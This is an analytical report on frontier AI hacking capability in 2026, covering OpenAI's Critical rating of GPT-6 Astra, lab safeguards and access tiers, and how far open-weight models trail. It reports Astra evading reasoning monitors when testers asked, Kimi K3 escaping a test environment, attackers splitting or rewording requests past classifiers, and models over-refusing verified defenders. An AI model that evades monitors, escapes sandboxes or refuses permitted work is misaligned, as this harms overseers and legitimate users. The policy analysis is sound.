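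If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI has to start work on the matching safeguards before making a formal finding. In practice it has gone further, treating models as though they had crossed the threshold when it was unsure whether they had.

Developers borrow from each other's rules. OpenAI wrote that it drew partly on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which dangers to track, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel a practice in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

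### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking in late 2025. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach a High cybersecurity risk rating.

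In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. GPT-5.4 followed in March. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes it as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections designed for High cyber capability, which the company extended from GPT-5.3-Codex.

In June, Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners because it didn't have good enough safeguards. By then, OpenAI had released several models with strong hacking skills to the public. The two companies therefore disagreed about both how dangerous the models were and how well safeguards work.

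On 7 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then restricted the model's access to networks and tools, added encryption to protect its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules, but let other work continue.

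Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

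OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

### The evidence on Astra

In the most important tests, Astra attacked widely used software in a laboratory. OpenAI's security experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra received the source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and it could run up to 64 subordinate agents.

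OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards that the company published with the model, describes two successes. In the first, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version that ordinary users have, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that version. This took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra started from an account with few privileges and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

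The browser exploit lets a malicious web page run commands on someone's computer, and the operating-system exploit lets a person who can already run commands take over the machine. An attacker who had both for the same computer could go from a web page to complete control. OpenAI withheld the product names because users might not have patches yet, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exploits can be combined.

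The benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, but it may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol there too, and used two zero-days the testers didn't know about.

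The first condition for a Critical rating requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. Astra plausibly meets that requirement, depending on how strictly one reads "hardened". OpenAI described full attacks on one browser and one operating system. In another internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 software components, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI modelled these components on parts of its own systems but does not depend on them alone for its security. Irregular's outside tests, described earlier, produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

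The outside evidence is better for the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. On Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy network, which nobody was defending, also makes OpenAI's rating look reasonable.

OpenAI had also run out of tests for the lower level, High. By September it had retired two tests it had used to identify High models, because the newest models scored nearly perfectly on them.

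### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI may release a model rated "Critical" if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its framework never banned such a release, although Axios described Critical in December 2025 as the level at which models are unsafe to release.

For Astra, the company focused on three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. It had to guard against both people using Astra for such attacks and Astra starting one without instructions.

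OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company went ahead with releasing Astra. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. The company believed these measures were sufficient and wanted defenders to benefit from the model. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to add other vetted defenders later.

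OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this reasoning is less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra would do this in ordinary use, and in its tests the model respected security limits more often than its predecessor. The findings about monitoring still weaken OpenAI's argument, because the company relies on monitoring as a second line of defence and needs it to work when training has failed.

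On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to a few vetted customers and again gave a Critical rating, up from High for the model's predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A later section describes how that model behaved in tests.

### Developers that cut the skill itself

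OpenAI's approach only works if the company keeps control of the model. Tencent, the Chinese technology group, planned to publish the weights of its Hy4 model, so it tried to limit what the model learned. During training, Tencent filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing but kept "defensive" material, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent (2026) announced the model on 4 November and promised the weights and a system card within days.

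Moonshot AI also reduced the offensive skill of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. An earlier model, Kimi K3, had broken out of one of AISI's test environments, although it did not try to attack other companies. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. They also report that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without weights, so nobody can download and alter the full version.

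Alibaba's choice to keep the new model's weights was a significant change, because its Qwen models have been among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world. Alibaba can now monitor how people use the new model and close accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but earlier Qwen models remain on people's computers. Keeping the weights also makes it easier to charge for access, so safety may not be the only motive.

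Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, said models would eventually be able to do real harm. The companies also had a legal reason to be careful, because in October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets.

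The proposed ban probably does not explain everything. Training a large model usually takes months, so Tencent may well have chosen its filter before October, unless it expected the proposal or filtered only the last stages of training. Z.AI published its model in August, before the proposal appeared.

### Nobody outside has shown how much the cuts removed

Tencent described what it removed from the training data, but the description doesn't show how much worse Hy4 became at hacking. Ding and Anderson cite no outside measurement of the cuts at any of these companies. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no method could eliminate the risk.

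Outsiders could measure the effect of filtering more easily in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because they can run and retrain an open-weight model themselves. They could first compare Hy4 with an unfiltered model that is equally good at ordinary programming. If Hy4 wrote far fewer working exploits, the filtering would probably be part of the reason. They could then train Hy4 on the missing material and record how much data and computing it took to restore the skill.

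An attacker pays to restore the skill only once, so the cost per attempt falls as the number of attempts rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that retraining the model costs $100,000 and the gang then makes 10,000 attempts. Retraining adds $10 to the $50 cost of each attempt. If a successful theft earns $50,000, the gang needs a success rate of 0.12% to break even, instead of 0.1%. A gang that made only ten attempts would pay an extra $10,000 for each one and would need to succeed about 20% of the time, the figure for a skilled human hacker in the earlier example.

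The cut would therefore deter small gangs much more than large ones, but only until somebody shared a retrained copy, because nobody else would then have to pay for retraining. Even then, the cut would still help if the retrained model hacked less well than one trained on offensive material throughout, which the second test would check.

The filter could also make Hy4 less useful to defenders, such as security analysts who reverse-engineer malware to understand it. Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models have better defensive abilities, but a model that knows little about penetration testing may be of limited use to the tester the pump company hired. A fair test would measure both offensive and defensive work.

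### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI builds the model, defines the danger levels, decides which level the model has reached and profits if the model goes on sale. Under its rules, it commits to independent evaluations only when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and such evaluations are "available and feasible". It may consult outside experts, but its own leadership makes the final decision.

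OpenAI has misjudged one of its own models before, even though its staff knew the most about it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

However, OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue for High and avoid the duties attached to Critical. Its choice is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that a seller will always understate the danger.

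The judgement about safeguards is harder to check. AISI can test whether a model can break into a network, and other testers can repeat the work. But the framework gives no maximum probability of catastrophe that would count as "sufficiently" small. OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard should work, assesses the remaining risk in an internal report, and publishes a summary of that report. It says the full report contains information that could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a successful trick for bypassing a safeguard, but a weaker reason to withhold the targets.

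On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work as assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors will examine the models' alignment (whether they act as intended), the safeguards and the monitoring systems. They could provide some of the missing evidence about safeguards, but providing it would not in itself give them the power to stop a release.

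### Warnings as advertising

When a lab warns that a model can break into well-protected systems, customers also learn that the model is powerful. OpenAI briefed reporters on Astra's Critical rating two days before the release, and in its announcement it also promoted Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders access to stronger cyber tools. Security companies looking for the best bug-finding model may well find a Critical rating attractive.

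OpenAI answered in its August warning that the public and the security community should know about a possible shift in capabilities. It also delayed research, used computing power for monitoring and warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, which an advertiser would normally avoid telling them.

These measures are weaker evidence about Astra than they first appear, because the Hugging Face break-in gave the company another reason to take them. It would have had to secure its training systems whatever rating it gave Astra, and it began the two-week pause in training in response to the break-in.

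The details of the evidence are more persuasive. OpenAI admitted that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score might be inflated and that its first browser exploit had worked on a less protected version, facts that a company making a pure sales pitch would have left out. OpenAI also says it reported the new flaws to the affected software's maintainers. Once patches are available, it could name the products and let independent researchers confirm that the flaws were real and as serious as it claimed.

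### Rules written under competition

OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

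These conditions give the public some protection against developers quietly weakening their safeguards to keep up with each other, but less against a careless rival. If another developer published the weights of a Critical model, that model would have almost no effective safeguards, and OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more cautious than that developer. OpenAI would then have to rely on its own judgement that the extra risk was small. The formula in the earlier section on release shows why a company might sincerely reach that conclusion.

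OpenAI justified Astra's release by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, not that a rival had made them pointless. A stronger complaint is about timing. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when it already thought Astra might have reached Critical, it still described the update as future work. Two weeks later it rated Astra against the 2025 definitions.

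OpenAI also never stopped all work on the model. Its framework requires a halt only until the company has specified a Critical standard for safeguards, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it strengthened its safeguards. This may have complied with the rule, but the August and September announcements give no completion date for the standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI finished it before continuing work on the model.

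OpenAI has responded to criticism that it loosened its framework by saying the old one was too narrow. The company wrote it mainly to govern releases, and by August the dangers of training and testing models internally had become much clearer. The changes it announced that month all added precautions. The revised framework will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions, particularly whether it keeps the duty to halt development and the conditions for responding to a rival.

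Under those conditions, OpenAI cannot cite Tencent's and Moonshot's models as a reason to weaken its safeguards if the Chinese developers' cuts have really kept the models well below Critical. OpenAI might be able to cite them if someone cheaply restores the missing skill.

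## Whether safeguards stop misuse, and what they cost defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic let the public use models that can hack, and depend on safeguards to keep criminals from using that skill. A safeguard can fail by letting a model help criminals attack a company, or by stopping the model from helping the company find the flaw first. Stricter safeguards give criminals less help but turn away more defenders. In 2026 both companies tried to ease this problem by checking who their users were and blocking fewer requests from those who passed.

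### What each layer can see

Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its models to refuse harmful hacking requests, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The model can use everything in the conversation to decide whether to refuse, including the user's reason for the request, but it cannot check whether that reason is true. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from an honest programmer or from someone who stole the code.

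Classifiers check requests and answers separately from the main model, so a user who persuades the model to help still has to get past them. But classifiers cannot verify a user's purpose either. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its classifiers let anyone search source code for flaws but blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs, SecurityWeek reported. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's access programme, says Anthropic blocks some activities for everyone, such as writing ransomware, and unlocks others for users it has checked.

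Account monitoring looks for patterns over days or weeks. It led Anthropic to ban the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, which were only some of those it banned for malicious cyber activity that year, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Monitoring often reveals an attacker's purpose only after the attacker has done some damage, and it requires the company to keep records of what its users do.

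Identity checks tie an account to a person or an organisation. An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Anthropic then knows who applied, but not how they will use the account.

Attackers can weaken the first two layers by dividing up the work. Most of an intrusion consists of ordinary tasks that administrators do every day, such as listing a company's machines, reading an error message or sorting a folder of documents. When an attacker requests these tasks separately, as GTG-1002 did, the model and the classifiers may let them through because they are harmful only in combination. Account monitoring is more likely to link the requests, but each AI company sees only its own service, and an attacker can use several.

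### Why a good classifier blocks so much honest work

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in a thousand is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The number of honest requests it flags for each malicious one is

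(0.01 × 999) / (0.95 × 1) ≈ 10.5.

The company could loosen the classifier so that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest requests. If it then caught 80% of the malicious ones, it would interrupt about 100 honest requests instead of 999, but 20 malicious requests would get through instead of five.

A small error rate also adds up over a day's work. If the pump company's tester sends 200 requests through an agent, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, she has an 87% chance of at least one interruption. Her real chance is probably higher, because her requests look more like attacks than the average user's do. Repetition also helps attackers get past the safeguards. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success, unless the AI company closed the account first.

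The same arithmetic explains why the companies relax their classifiers for verified users. If only one request in 10,000 from this group is malicious, the classifier flags about 105 honest requests for each malicious one it catches. It disrupts honest users nearly as much as before but catches far fewer attackers.

### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds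 of teams, but at first only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use the new model.

CyberScoop reported that by May the company had three levels of access under the name Daybreak: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks for defensive work, and a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised tasks. In August it introduced two tiers for approved users. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for authorised attacks, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

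OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

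Blue turns off request screening but keeps the model's trained refusal. Removing the screening made almost no difference for these openly offensive requests, so trained refusal did nearly all the blocking. Screening may matter more when someone has already tricked the model.

Most of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from differences in refusals rather than skill. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench and on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. A criminal who got into a Red account would therefore mainly gain a model that rarely refuses.

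OpenAI's next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, refuses less and is more capable. On RemoteExploitBench, which tests attacks on business software such as GitLab, it completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. CNA reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 working exploits with the same testing system. The project cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, or about $1,270 per working exploit.

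OpenAI added stricter controls for GPT-6 Cyber. The model has to check in with the company more often during high-risk work, and customers can connect only from approved internet addresses. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that OpenAI watches work on critical infrastructure more closely. In tests, GPT-6 Cyber left out-of-scope services alone 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That protects against an agent that strays out of scope during honest work, but does little against a user who lies about which machines they have permission to test.

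### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level, which reduced the blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, the company merged it with Project Glasswing and created three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The table compares the terms on Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December with the Daybreak terms that OpenAI listed at the end of November.

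| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | Fewer refusals on older models only, unless the organisation also has Red |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research, with GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
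| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | No penetration testing or exploit development |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Review together with the US government |

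Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) and mass data destruction. It also refuses any request that states a malicious purpose, but a careful attacker will not state one.

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide more than proof of identity. An in-house team needs proof of its organisation's security programme and the team's experience, and every member needs a background check. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply evidence of recent client work.

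These checks should deter criminals who want a quick anonymous account, but they are less likely to stop a state that can set up a plausible company and wait a year. Anthropic seems aware of this. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

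### Anthropic's test of its own safeguards

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten challenges five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security gives the results for the tiers, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the score without safeguards.

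| Access | Blocked at some point | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The tiers work as Anthropic intended when the model gets a plainly offensive task. Red Team Access also barely hinders authorised testers on this benchmark, since their success rate is about the same as the rate without safeguards. The 67.6% figure is not a whole number of successes out of 50, so Anthropic must have used a different number of trials or another scoring method for it. The two rates are so close that this hardly matters.

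The result for Defense Access is harder to judge. The safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the four they missed all succeeded, so most of the blocked attempts failed only because of the safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. But the four successes may all have come from one or two challenges that looked harmless, and 46 blocked attempts should attract a reviewer's attention.

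Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could share advanced skills safely with more defenders. The results support that confidence for users who are honest about what they are doing. All fifty direct attempts failed at the first prompt, which shows that the safeguards block an obvious attack, the easiest case. A determined attacker would disguise the task, split it up, watch which versions got blocked and try again. The benchmark also leaves out account monitoring, which should matter most against a patient attacker, and does not measure how often the safeguards block honest work.

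The Astra models broke into Zero Energy in AISI's tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so AISI's scores measure the models' hacking ability without safeguards rather than how well the safeguards prevent misuse.

CrowdStrike found Claude Code in all four of the campaigns it described from May to August 2026, and whoever robbed the South Korean banks used it too. So at least some attackers, including the Indonesian one with little training, have got harmful work out of a model with safeguards. These cases show that safeguards can fail, but not how often, because attackers who give up after a few refusals have no victims and don't appear in security companies' reports.

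The PaperCut attacker avoided the problem by running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's programming tool. A lab's safeguards work only on its own models, so they may send some attackers to other models. That still helps defenders if those models are worse at hacking.

### What defenders lose

By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was especially strict. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5, which it released later, to step in about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The reduction suggests that Anthropic had been blocking many questions it was willing to answer, though it may also reflect Opus 5's weaker ability to write exploits.

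Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests after they had passed the company's checks, and the 57.3% completion rate supports their account. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5-Cyber's successor took less than a day to finish some work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. He credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, so his example doesn't show how much time was lost to refusals alone. He was also a customer whom OpenAI chose to quote.

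Some blocks can be lifted quickly. A researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the verification programme that afternoon. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days. For Red Team Access the target is two weeks, and high demand has made reviews take longer. That is a long wait for a firm dealing with an intruder on its network, as Hugging Face was when commercial models refused to read its attack logs.

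People who work alone lose the most, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts individual applications for the tier that covers penetration testing, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Independent researchers find many flaws in other people's software, and they often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. If the pump company's tester is self-employed, she can get help with checking a flaw but probably not with the rest of her job. Even if she worked at a larger firm, she would need separate approval from Anthropic to use Claude for clients.

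OpenAI's restrictions on its newest models have a similar effect. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but a firm with only Blue gets the same blocks as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complain the restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is only partly right. Defenders can run those models too, but they lose the head start that a stronger closed model could have given them.

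The security requirements may also exclude firms that need help, because a firm with weak security would have to improve it before it could join the programme and get Claude's help. Anthropic requires every organisation in the programme to use a second proof of identity at login, and from 15 December 2026 it accepts only kinds that resist phishing. Most British businesses in the survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no such protection. Anthropic has a good reason for the rule, since a thief could use a poorly protected account to attack other firms.

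Both companies want to be able to see what permissive models are doing, and neither programme automatically includes zero data retention, under which the company stores no prompts or answers. Anthropic requires organisations to accept data storage in order to join, unless they already have an exemption. A security team's stored prompts and answers may describe unpatched flaws in its own network, and those details would be valuable to anyone who broke into the lab. A testing firm may also have promised its clients not to share such details with anyone.

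Anthropic has responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. It was still not generally available in early December. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention to set up a system called Private Safety Processing, and lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their work used for training.

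### How the labs justify the cost

OpenAI says access should depend on clear criteria and automated checks rather than on the company's manual decisions. The rules for Blue roughly follow this principle, but those for Red do not, because individuals cannot apply and a firm that meets the published conditions may still be refused GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic says its public models still help anyone review code, patch known flaws and search source code they own, so the pump company's two IT staff could do much of their work without joining any programme. Anthropic also admits that its safeguards will wrongly block some approved users while it refines them. In June it said that safeguards good enough for a general release did not yet exist. The October programme is consistent with that statement, because it gives the Mythos models only to people Anthropic has checked.

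In April, OpenAI thought its safeguards were sufficient for broad release of its current models, and it expected versions of those safeguards to be sufficient for more powerful models. By August, it was delaying Astra to strengthen the safeguards.

### Measuring both sides of the trade-off

To test its safeguards fairly, a company would hire skilled people to pose as attackers on its live service, without telling the staff who monitor it. Each tester would get an account, a fixed budget and several weeks to complete an intrusion on a private cyber range. The company would count how many finished before it stopped them. Most accounts would be ordinary, but some should be verified, because an attacker with a verified account could use the more permissive models and do the most damage.

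A test with too few testers may not show whether restricting a model is better than releasing it widely. In the earlier example of a wide release, safeguards stopped 75% of a possible $240 million in damage, and restricting the model cost defenders $40 million. If safeguards stopped 15 of 20 testers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so the remaining damage could be anywhere from $24 million to $120 million. That range includes the $40 million cost of restriction, so the test would not show which policy was better. If safeguards stopped 150 of 200 testers, the plausible range would narrow to roughly 69% to 80%, and the remaining damage would be between $48 million and $74 million, making restriction the better choice throughout the range.

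A separate experiment should measure how much the safeguards hinder defenders. Anthropic already has more qualified applicants for Red Team Access than it can review quickly. It could admit those who pass review in random order, then compare how many flaws the early entrants and those who waited had fixed after three months. If those who waited had fixed nearly as many, the restrictions would be hindering defenders less than researchers fear. An outside body such as AISI should run both studies, since the labs would otherwise be evaluating safeguards they built and a programme they sell.

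## How much time withholding a model buys

Withholding a model helps only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, and it may do little to stop attackers who don't need one that good. For example, a gang that breaks into firms like the pump company through unpatched software may do well enough with a cheap model that anyone can download.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. It estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

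AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar success rate and measured the gap between their release dates. AISI did the same with The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, where the open models did worse. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few such test environments, and because a model that gets stuck may lack a hacking skill or may only have lost track of a long plan.

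Later tests of newer models gave similar gaps. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished one attempt in ten (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, had averaged 16 steps and never finished. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as high on Epoch AI's index of cyber skill as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

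| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
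| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. A bigger problem is that the closed models that the open ones matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which improved on earlier models unusually quickly. An open model that took four months to match Opus 4.6 may need much longer to match Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how long that will take.

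A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in skill. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model about six months behind and wrote that the gap had shrunk but "the months are denser now". AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months, so a six-month gap would mean that the closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. If time horizons doubled every three months, the same gap would mean tasks four times as long.

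The difference was largest on the hardest tasks. On ExploitBench, the leading American models took full control of the program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 produced no verified solution on FrontierCyber, which tests models against off-the-shelf products. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of its challenges. Withholding a model therefore probably gives the makers of browsers and operating systems more time than it gives a company with an unpatched website.

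If the gap of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra will appear between January and April 2027. It could come later if Chinese developers keep cutting hacking skill from their models, or if they stop publishing weights.

### Whether Anthropic's forecast came true

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began in December 2026 and ends in June 2027.

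Anthropic thinks such models came early. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after that delay was due to end, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

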